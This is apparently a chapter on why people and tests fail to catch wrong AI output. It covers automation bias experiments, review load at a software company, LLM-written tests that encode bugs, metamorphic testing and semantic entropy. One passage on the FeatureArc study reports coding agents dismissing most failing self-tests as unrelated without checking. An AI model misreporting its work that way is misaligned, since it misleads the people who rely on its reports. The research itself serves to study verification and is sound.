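People also accept wrong output because it comes from a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an influential 2010 account by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes the bias to how people divide their limited attention.

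*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

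Those suggestions were categories on a scale, with no accompanying prose. The review calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Experiments with language models can show that people defer to them, but few can measure how much of that deference is due to the language.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Of the 359 participants in the first study, 121 worked alone and 238 could ask ChatGPT within the survey. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, always with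 a short explanation.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer without thinking the problem through. In their study, participants who asked ChatGPT followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Participants working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident overall than people without it.

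Deferring to the assistant wasn't foolish from the participants' point of view, although a miss rate of 0.8 is alarming. About half of the assistant's answers were correct, and averaging the two figures gives about 51% right with the assistant, slightly better than working alone. Participants also chose when to ask. They asked on about half the puzzles, presumably more often when they were unsure.

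Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by using questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the questions without an AI, but only 6% when they could ask one. In the last, where the advice appeared automatically, the share fell from 35% to 1%.

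The third experiment, with 812 participants, also asked people how confident they were. Among participants who weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI got 28% right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, while those with AI got 10% right and rated theirs at 76. Marcoccia and colleagues say that sensible delegation can't explain the result because the advice was usually wrong. That goes too far, since participants couldn't have known that this model was bad at film details. The experiment does show that readers noticed no warning in the wrong answers, and that having an answer on the screen nearly stopped people from admitting that they didn't know. A reviewer at the bank needs to admit that he doesn't know, because that is what makes him check the fee schedule.

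People relied more on LLMs than on other people in the last of four experiments that Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for one of the two possible answers. They relied on LLM advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. The researchers had told the models to persuade, which the bank would not tell its assistant to do. The questions were also so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

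Fluent wrong text can also mislead people with professional knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it, and those with the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, puts the average score at 84.9% with sound suggestions and 14 percentage points lower with flawed ones. It concludes that training doesn't solve the problem, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course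 helped.

### When readers do catch errors

Shaw and Nave found that readers improve when they have a reason to check and learn how they are doing. In their third study, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other group had neither. Treating a followed answer as accepted and an overridden one as rejected gives the two error rates, along with the factor (1 − *f*)/*m* by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct:

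| Group | Wrong answers accepted (*m*) | Correct answers rejected (*f*) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 79.8% | 7.3% | 1.16 |
| Third study, no payment or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% | 1.10 |
| Third study, payment and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% | 1.60 |

Suppose that 80% of an assistant's answers are correct before anyone reviews them. Of the answers the unpaid group in the third study accepted, about 81% would be correct, compared with about 86% for the paid group. The paid group rejected more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the correct ones, so they weren't simply more suspicious of everything.

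The study can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, but other experiments suggest that feedback accounted for much of the improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, without telling them during the task which answers were correct. With these incentives, people who had AI asked it for advice somewhat less often, and their share of correct answers rose only from 10% to 17%. Extra effort could do little to help, though, because the questions were about film details, and nobody can work out the colour of a uniform by thinking harder.

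Jones and colleagues varied whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, participants trusted a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without it, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Feedback works by supplying the test oracle that reviewers of generated text usually lack, but it requires somebody who knows the correct answer.

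Sources can also help, as long as they support the claims they are cited for. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an LLM's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

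The doctors also judged whether the citations supported each answer. When the model was wrong and they saw no support for its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation did support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions where doctors saw support for a wrong answer may have been more confusing. Trusting a citation that seemed to support the answer was also reasonable, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most of the doctors who rated them saw support, and on 65.8% of the others.

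The bank's assistant could easily mislead a reviewer with an accurate quotation. If it quoted the line of the fee schedule that sets the 2% charge, the quotation would seem to support €2, and the reviewer would have to read on to the minimum charge to find the error.

In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still accepted many of the errors. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, and that people who trusted AI more followed more.

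### When errors become rare

A better model makes fewer errors, but reviewers may then miss a larger share of those that remain. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage, call this the prevalence effect. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. A reviewer who has read 200 correct answers in a row is in a similar position, but reading prose differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect may be different.

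The experiments on AI advice are only indirect evidence. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, but the review describes no comparison group that skipped those ten, and errors weren't rare, at 12 in 40. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on LLMs from the start and to rely on them less only after seeing evidence of errors. If so, a run of correct answers mainly preserves people's existing trust by giving them no reason to withdraw it.

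The miss rate can also rise without reviewers becoming less careful. If developers fix the obvious errors first, the remaining ones are harder to see, so reviewers will miss a larger share of them.

Even so, a higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. With a miss rate of 40%, the bank's reviewer let 40 of 100 wrong answers through. If a better model gives only 10 wrong answers in 1,000 and the reviewer, now less alert, misses 80% of them, 8 reach customers. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a reviewer who starts at 40% can get worse by a factor of 2.5 at most. If the model's errors fall by more than that, fewer will reach customers however careless the reviewer becomes.

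The review becomes much less valuable, because the reviewer used to catch 60 errors in every 1,000 answers and now catches 2, for the same wages. The danger is that the bank still counts him as a safeguard and lets the assistant handle larger sums because a person reads everything it writes.

### Checking costs more than writing

Generated text also passes because there is too much of it to check carefully. Kostakos estimates that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers can respond by reading less of each text or by deferring to it more often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more often as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

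He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this pressure at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging adds it to the shared version, normally after a colleague reviews it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

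Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

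The share of pull requests with at least one comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. It looks as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention and approved most of the extra pull requests with little scrutiny. But reviewers may have read carefully before approving silently, and we can't tell from the records whether they did.

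### What a revert rate can show

He and colleagues found no sign, in the measures they had, that the company's code had got worse, as it should have if weaker review lets more errors through. Developers can revert a change that causes trouble by undoing it with another pull request, and these reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests over the period. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code within 7 or 14 days of merging a change labelled as AI-written.

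This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the reader experiments. If reviewers had begun approving many changes that immediately broke the product, developers would have had to undo a lot of them. The automated reviewers may have caught some of the faults people no longer looked for, and many of the lost comments may never have prevented faults.

Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Let *w* be the share of merged changes that are faulty and *d* the share of those faults that end in a revert. The revert rate is then roughly *w* × *d*. If 10% of changes are faulty and developers revert one in five of them, the rate is 2%. If 20% are faulty and developers revert only one in ten, the rate is still 2%. The second case is plausible, because overworked reviewers who miss a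 fault before merging may also be slow to notice it afterwards.

Timing can also make the revert rate look too low. A revert comes after the change it undoes, so when output is growing fast, this month's reverts undo changes from last month's smaller output but count against this month's larger output. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and later maintenance problems. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but don't rule out slower damage.

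Most generated text gives even weaker signals than code, because a program can crash or fail an automated test, while a wrong sentence triggers no error. The bank's nearest equivalent to a revert rate is its complaint rate. A customer who expected a €2 fee and paid €3 may never notice, and few people write to their bank about one euro. If the bank cut its reviewing in half and complaints stayed flat, the manager would know only that the assistant wasn't making mistakes big enough to make customers complain.

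## Letting the model write its own expected results

A tester who has no expected results can ask an LLM to write some. This takes seconds, and the resulting test cases look like any others. How useful they are depends on where the model got the expected results. Most of the evidence comes from studies of program code, because researchers can run the same test on a faulty program and a corrected one and see whether the outcome differs.

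### How a bug becomes the expected result

Suppose the bank calculates the withdrawal fee with this function, whose author forgot the €3 minimum:

```python
def withdrawal_fee(amount):
    return round(0.02 * amount, 2)
```

A developer asks a model to write tests for the function. The model has only the code to go on, so it infers that the bank charges 2% and writes:

```python
assert withdrawal_fee(200) == 4.00
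assert withdrawal_fee(100) == 2.00
```

Both tests pass. The test for €200 is harmless, because that fee is €4 with or without the minimum. The test for €100 records the bug as correct behaviour. If a colleague later adds the minimum, this test will fail, and somebody will have to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, run each generated test on the faulty code and on the corrected code, and sort the tests by the two outcomes:

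| Kind of test | Expected result in the bank example | On the faulty code | On the corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | €100 costs €3 | Fails | Passes |
| Fault-enforcing | €100 costs €2 | Passes | Fails |
| Weak | €200 costs €4 | Passes | Passes |
| Invalid | €100 costs €5 | Fails | Fails |

Many test generators make the problem worse by running each new test on the existing code and, if it fails, asking the model to revise it or discarding it. That is sensible when the code is right, because a failing test must then be wrong. But if the code is faulty and the model has somehow learned about the minimum, its correct "€3" fails and the generator asks for a revision. Every test that survives passes on the faulty code, so it can only be weak or fault-enforcing, and the miss rate for that fault is 1 however good the model is.

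### Tests written from faulty code

In *Do LLMs generate test oracles that capture the actual or the expected program behaviour?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on code from 24 open-source Java projects. They planted faults in some of the code and asked the model whether given expected results were correct. Its accuracy was below 50%, and it tended to judge the results by what the code did instead of what the code was meant to do. It did up to 16% better when the tests had names written by developers. A name such as "minimum fee applies" gives the model information about the code's purpose that it can't get from a faulty calculation.

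Two years later, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how many fewer faults a model's tests detect when it sees the code first. Five small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for three collections of Python exercises. The researchers kept the faulty programs whose faults weren't too obvious and had the models write tests for them. They let the models repair only tests that wouldn't compile, so the rule about keeping passing tests didn't affect the results. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the exercise alone, before any code, detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help.

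Even 25% is low, probably in part because a model that misreads an exercise when writing the program may misread it the same way when writing the test.

To catch a fault, a test needs an input that triggers it and a correct expected result. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured these separately, using the same five models and 6,066 faults in LLM-written programs. On average, the inputs triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults, depending on how the researchers selected the tests. The expected results detected only 1% to 2%. The tests therefore missed at least 94% of the faults that showed up in the output.

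Basili and Selby's human testers overlooked about 30% of the faults that showed up. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human testers had a specification and Hamidi and colleagues had deliberately excluded the easy faults. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and gave the model only the task description and an input known to trigger the fault, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case, it rose from 1% to 28.6%.

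Charoosaei and colleagues moved from exercises to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They took 145 merged pull requests, planted small faults in the changed code, and kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests enforced the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The rest were weak or invalid. They could count the revealing tests only because they kept tests that still failed after six rounds of revision. Ordinary tools would have discarded those tests.

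In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function in the default way raised an error. The generated test asserted that the default call should raise an error.

The researchers also followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through the projects' later changes, and 83% to 91% still passed with their fault present at the end. Tests written by the projects' developers later failed on the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. These results show that later changes to the surrounding code rarely correct a wrong expected result. They don't measure how long a real bug would last, because the researchers put the fault back into each new version of the code.

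Generating more tests does little to solve the problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between the number of tests in a generated suite and the share of real bugs it detects, even when the models wrote the tests from correct code.

### Tests written from a description

A model that can't see the code can't copy expected results from it. It has to work them out itself, and its mistakes tend to come from that step. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, write complete tests from descriptions of what a function should do, then examined each faulty test by hand. On six of seven benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input. On the seventh, no faulty test had an invalid input.

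When the researchers supplied the inputs, the same model gave the right output for 72% of the tests on HumanEval, a code benchmark, but got every test right for only about 16% of the exercises. A developer who runs the model's tests for an exercise on a correct program will therefore usually see at least one failure. Huang and colleagues raised accuracy by having several copies of a model debate each expected output and then checking it against a second program that the model had written.

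Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, found similar weaknesses in two models with seven and nine billion parameters. They used programming competition problems for which they had several programs accepted as correct by the competition, and considered only inputs on which all of these programs gave the same output. The models' expected outputs matched that shared output 44% and 59% of the time on the problems the researchers had used to develop their method, and 28% and 50% of the time on a separate set.

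Liang and colleagues found that replacing the model's expected output with the output of one accepted program creates a different error, because a program may return something even for an input that the problem doesn't allow. For example, a correct fee function would return €3 for a withdrawal of −€100, although the fee schedule has no rule for negative withdrawals. A test that expects €3 would wrongly fail other correct programs. Relying on one program made a method for improving tests look 9 to 15 percentage points better than it was.

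These mistakes are at least easier to notice than a copied bug. If a model works from the fee schedule and wrongly gives €4 as the expected fee for a €100 withdrawal, a correct function fails the test, and the developer has a reason to investigate.

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tested whether models given only a requirement follow it. They took ten real bugs from one Java project, described the intended behaviour in everyday language, and asked five models to write code that computes the expected result. They compared this code with their own reading of the requirement and with the actual program:

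| Model | Agreement with the requirement | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

The differences are small because the program and the requirement agreed on 95.8% of cases, which limited the gap for any model to about four points. Four of the five models matched the requirement more often than they matched the program. The study is only a pilot. Ma and Eisty also wrote the requirements after seeing how developers had fixed each bug, whereas a real requirement may leave out the detail that matters.

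### When seeing the code helps

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) reports evidence to the contrary. The study tested GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, both old models by now, on 36 real bugs from Java projects. For each bug, the models received an input that triggers it but not the expected result, and were not told there was a bug. They wrote an expected result that distinguished the faulty version from the corrected one in about 40% of attempts when given only the test input, and in 54% when also shown the whole faulty class.

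Much of that improvement came from more tests compiling. The share that compiled rose from 49% to 76%, since a model that can see the code can use the correct names. Dividing the share of correct tests by the share that compiled shows that about 82% of the compiling tests were correct when the model had seen no code, and about 70% when it had seen the faulty class. So the faulty code may still have misled the models, although the tests that compiled weren't the same ones in both cases.

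The result is still far better than the 1% to 2% that Hamidi and colleagues found. Bodicoat and colleagues supplied inputs that were certain to trigger the bug, and they didn't require the tests to pass on the faulty code. Real code also contains comments, which a model can use to write the right expected result. In one of the bugs, a comment above the faulty function describes a "deep copy", meaning a fully independent one, but the code makes a copy that still shares data with the original. If the bank's function had carried the comment "2%, minimum €3", the model might have written €3 for the €100 test.

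### Results for current coding agents

Nearly all these models are small, old or both, and a stronger model should make fewer mistakes in working out an answer. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten recent coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent extended features of real software projects in stages, 263 in all, from written requirements for each stage. The researchers then ran hidden tests that they had checked against the projects' real code.

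The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own last test passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The agent's pass therefore multiplied the odds that the work was correct by only about 1.1, roughly the same as acceptance did among Shaw and Nave's unpaid puzzle-solvers. Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in the study, passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages where its own last test passed and 68.1% of stages where it failed. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 54.5% and 46.4%.

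The requirements gave these agents an independent source of expected results, because they described the behaviour that the hidden tests checked. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests had covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the requirements explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet. An agent that misreads a requirement can build the misreading into both the program and the test.

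In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agents dismissed the failure as unrelated or older than their own work. They had confirmed this in only 23 stages by running the test on the earlier code.

The figures probably understate how much the agents' tests helped. When a test fails, the agent usually changes the code and tries again, so the tests may already have led it to fix many errors by the end of a stage. The study measures how much a reader should infer from the final "all tests pass", which is very little.

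### What an expected result can rest on

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies and classifies each by its oracle's "source of authority", meaning what a person could cite to defend the verdict.

| Main source of authority | Studies | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A description of intended behaviour | 35 | The fee schedule |
| The code or its existing tests | 17 | The function without the minimum |
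| The model's own knowledge | 17 | What banks usually charge |
| Criteria supplied by a person | 7 | An employee's decision about this answer |
| Another implementation | 5 | A fee calculator from a different team |
| An earlier version | 2 | Last year's function |
| Signs of failure in any program | 0 | A crash |

Two identical tests can get their expected results from different sources. An expected fee of €3 may come from the fee schedule, or the model may have guessed it from other banks' fees. The guess happens to be right, but it comes with no source for the developer to check, and a similar guess may be wrong for the next product.

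The studies discuss hallucination, in which the model asserts behaviour that the program doesn't have, more often than any other failure. It comes up in 60 of the 83 studies, and 44 observed it in their own results. Weak or missing checks come next, in 38 studies, while only 11 report checks so strict that they reject correct behaviour. Mughal and Bilal warn that how often researchers report a failure may not match how often it happens. Most studies judged a generated oracle by comparing it with a known one, and only 13 planted faults to see whether the oracle caught them.

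### Why independence matters more than accuracy

An expected result adds evidence only if it could differ from the program's output when the program is wrong. If the model copied the expected result from the code, the test passes whether the code is right or wrong. A pass then multiplies the odds that the code is right by (1 − *f*)/*m* = 1, which leaves them unchanged.

Suppose instead that a model reads only the fee schedule and gets 30% of the expected results wrong, and that when the code is wrong too, half of those mistakes match the code's. Then *f* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.15, and a pass multiplies the odds that the code is right by about 4.7. The bank gets many false alarms, but a pass is still some evidence that the code is right, which it would not be if the expected results came from a perfect copy of the code. If all the mistakes matched the code's, the multiplier would fall to 2.3.

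Independence is a matter of degree. A fresh session keeps the faulty code out of the model's context, but the same model may misread the schedule twice. A different model may misread the same ambiguous sentence. If the schedule itself is out of date, every expected result anyone derives from it will be wrong in the same way.

A January 2026 post on ploeh blog, a programming site, calls generated tests a ceremony unless somebody has seen them fail. It recommends breaking the code on purpose to check that the tests fail, or writing the tests before the code. Breaking the code exposes tests that check nothing, but it can't show that an expected result is right. If a developer changes the 2% in the bank's function to 5%, the test that expects €2 for €100 will fail as it should, but that expected result will still be wrong when she changes the rate back.

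*Zero2Repo* (2026) describes a benchmark for building software from scratch that combines both precautions. Its designers compute expected values independently of the program under test. They also deliberately damage working programs and require the tests to reject them.

Tests copied from code are still useful, as long as nobody treats them as proof that the code is correct. They record what the program does now, so they can show when a later change alters it. Even the wrong €2 test would alert the bank if someone accidentally changed the rate. Running generated inputs can also reveal crashes, which testers can recognise without an expected result. Konstantinou and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5-turbo's checks caught slightly more planted faults than checks from EvoSuite, an older tool that also records current behaviour.

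The colleague who put thirty questions to the bank's assistant could use a model in the same two ways. If he pastes in the assistant's answers and asks for expected results, the model may repeat the incorrect €2. If he pastes in only the fee schedule and the questions, it may give the correct €3, and he can check all thirty expected results against the schedule before he reads the assistant's answers.

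## Checks that need no known answer: changed inputs, repeated answers and second versions

Without an expected result, a tester can still compare outputs. If the assistant quotes €2 for a withdrawal in one conversation and €3 for the same withdrawal in the next, at least one answer is wrong, and a short program can detect the mismatch without being given the right fee. The tester can get a second output by changing the input in a known way, repeating the question, or giving it to another program.

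### Changing the input

Testers usually learn nothing more from a test once it has passed. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed using passed tests to build new ones, assuming the program is still faulty. One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, it correctly returns position 6. The neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, must then be at positions 5 and 7, so the tester searches for those too. The program finds neither, because it skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list.

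Another example is a program that looks for the shortest route between two points in a large network. It has no practical oracle, because nobody can easily check that a shorter route doesn't exist. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B equals the shortest distance from B to A. The tester swaps the two points and runs the program again. If the distances differ, at least one is wrong. Chen and colleagues expected a faulty program to make a different mistake in each direction, and the method works only when that happens.

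A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)), with *n* ≥ 2.

Here *f* is the program and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are its inputs. *R*ᵢ states how the inputs relate to one another, and *R*ₒ states how the outputs must then relate. For the network, *R*ᵢ is "*x*₂ is *x*₁ with the two points swapped" and *R*ₒ is "the two distances are equal". A test takes three steps:

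1. Run the program on an ordinary input, called the source input.
2. Change that input so that *R*ᵢ holds, and run the program on the result, called the follow-up input.
3. Check *R*ₒ, and report a violation if it is false.

If the relation is correct, a violation means that at least one output is wrong. If the outputs satisfy the relation, the tester still can't tell whether they are correct, but in practice accepts them.

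At the bank, the result depends on which relation the tester thinks of. The table shows four relations that hold for the fee schedule, each applied to an assistant that always charges 2%, even when the €3 minimum should apply.

| Relation | Correct fees | Assistant's fees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question doesn't change the fee for €100 | €3 and €3 | €2 and €2 | Passes |
| A larger withdrawal never costs less (€200 against €100) | €4 and €3 | €4 and €2 | Passes |
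| Two withdrawals of €50 never cost less than one of €100 | €6 and €3 | €2 and €2 | Passes |
| Two withdrawals of €50 cost more than one of €100 | €6 and €3 | €2 and €2 | Violation |

The relation that catches the error works because a customer who splits a small withdrawal pays the minimum twice. It holds for any total below €300 split into equal halves. But only someone who knows that there is a minimum would write it, and that person could probably have looked up the €3 as well. The relation still has advantages over an expected result, because the tester doesn't need to know how high the minimum is and a program can apply the relation to thousands of amounts. But because it doesn't check the size of the minimum, it would also pass an assistant that used a €5 minimum and quoted €5 for one withdrawal and €10 for two.

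### Metamorphic tests of language models

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. In most of them, the output should keep its meaning when someone paraphrases the input, misspells a word or adds an irrelevant sentence. They ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all old models by now, in about 561,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation. The rate was close to zero for some relations and 80% for one. GPT-4 had the lowest average, at 14%.

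The researchers then checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software they used, reports that between 0% and 70% of violations were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a bad follow-up input. For example, a routine that adds spelling mistakes turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile", so it was no longer really the same question. In other cases, the software didn't recognise that two differently worded outputs meant the same thing.

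Few of the violations were due to chance. The researchers repeated all 99,099 violating tests nine times, and 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs.

The questions came from collections with known answers, so the researchers could also see what the relations missed:

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% of tests | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

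The relation held in 27 of the 37 tests in which the source answer was wrong, a miss rate of about 0.73. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that the source answer was correct by only about 1.1. Cho and colleagues explain that a wrong answer to the source input often comes with a similar wrong answer to the follow-up. Some answers counted as wrong may have been acceptable, especially in a task that asked how two people or things were related, which could have several right answers. But the miss rate was between 0.7 and 0.9 in the other three tasks.

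These figures are for one relation at a time, and a tester who applied several to the same question would miss fewer errors. Metamorphic tests also find faults that labelled questions don't. In the 11% of tests where the source answer was right but the relation failed, the model had probably got the changed version wrong. So the method is better at finding inputs that a model gets wrong than at confirming that a particular answer is right.

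A violation is also harder to act on than an ordinary failed test. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, points out that a failed test of ordinary software directs the developer to a place in the code. With a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters, and the developer may have to settle for changing the prompt or filtering the output.

### Repeating the question

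Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a tester can also leave the question as it is and ask it several times. If the answers differ in meaning, the model has no settled answer. Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number:

1. Ask the same question several times, for example ten.
2. Group the answers into clusters with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. "€3" and "You will pay three euros" go into one cluster.
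3. For each cluster *C*, let *P*(*C*) be its share of the answers.
4. Calculate −Σ *P*(*C*) ln *P*(*C*).

If the assistant answers €3 nine times and €2 once, the semantic entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The bank could choose a threshold and send every question with higher entropy to a person.

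Ten answers of €2 give an entropy of 0, the same as ten answers of €3. Nine answers of €2 and one of €3 give 0.33 again, because the formula uses only the sizes of the clusters. A high value therefore marks a question as doubtful without showing which answer is right.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on six models and five sets of questions, from trivia to biology. Their main version also used the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, but a version that only counted answers worked about as well. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an older measure that treats each wording as a different answer. The human readers studied by Steyvers and colleagues had an AUC of about 0.59, although with different questions and models.

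Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar one. They wrote that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, such as when it has learned a common misconception.

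### Confident and wrong every time

That exception matters more when more of the errors are consistent. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 15 more times and separated the errors that never changed in meaning from those that did. Semantic entropy detected the changing errors with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUC on the consistent ones was only 0.36 to 0.54, and guessing would score 0.5. The low scores are almost inevitable because an error that never changes has an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain.

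They also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer changing errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, repeating the question will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. It was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases, so consistency was almost useless for judging whether an answer was right.

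Agreement was more useful with a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini. When participants had it reason step by step, its highly consistent answers were wrong 28% of the time. Across all models and question sets, agreement correlated only weakly with correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. These models are more than a year old, and GPQA was hard for them. On easier questions, a consistent answer is more likely to be right because most answers are right.

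In another test, *BEACON* (2026) reported an AUC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy. The researchers had an interest in the comparison because the paper presents their own rival method, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals and scores up to 0.825.

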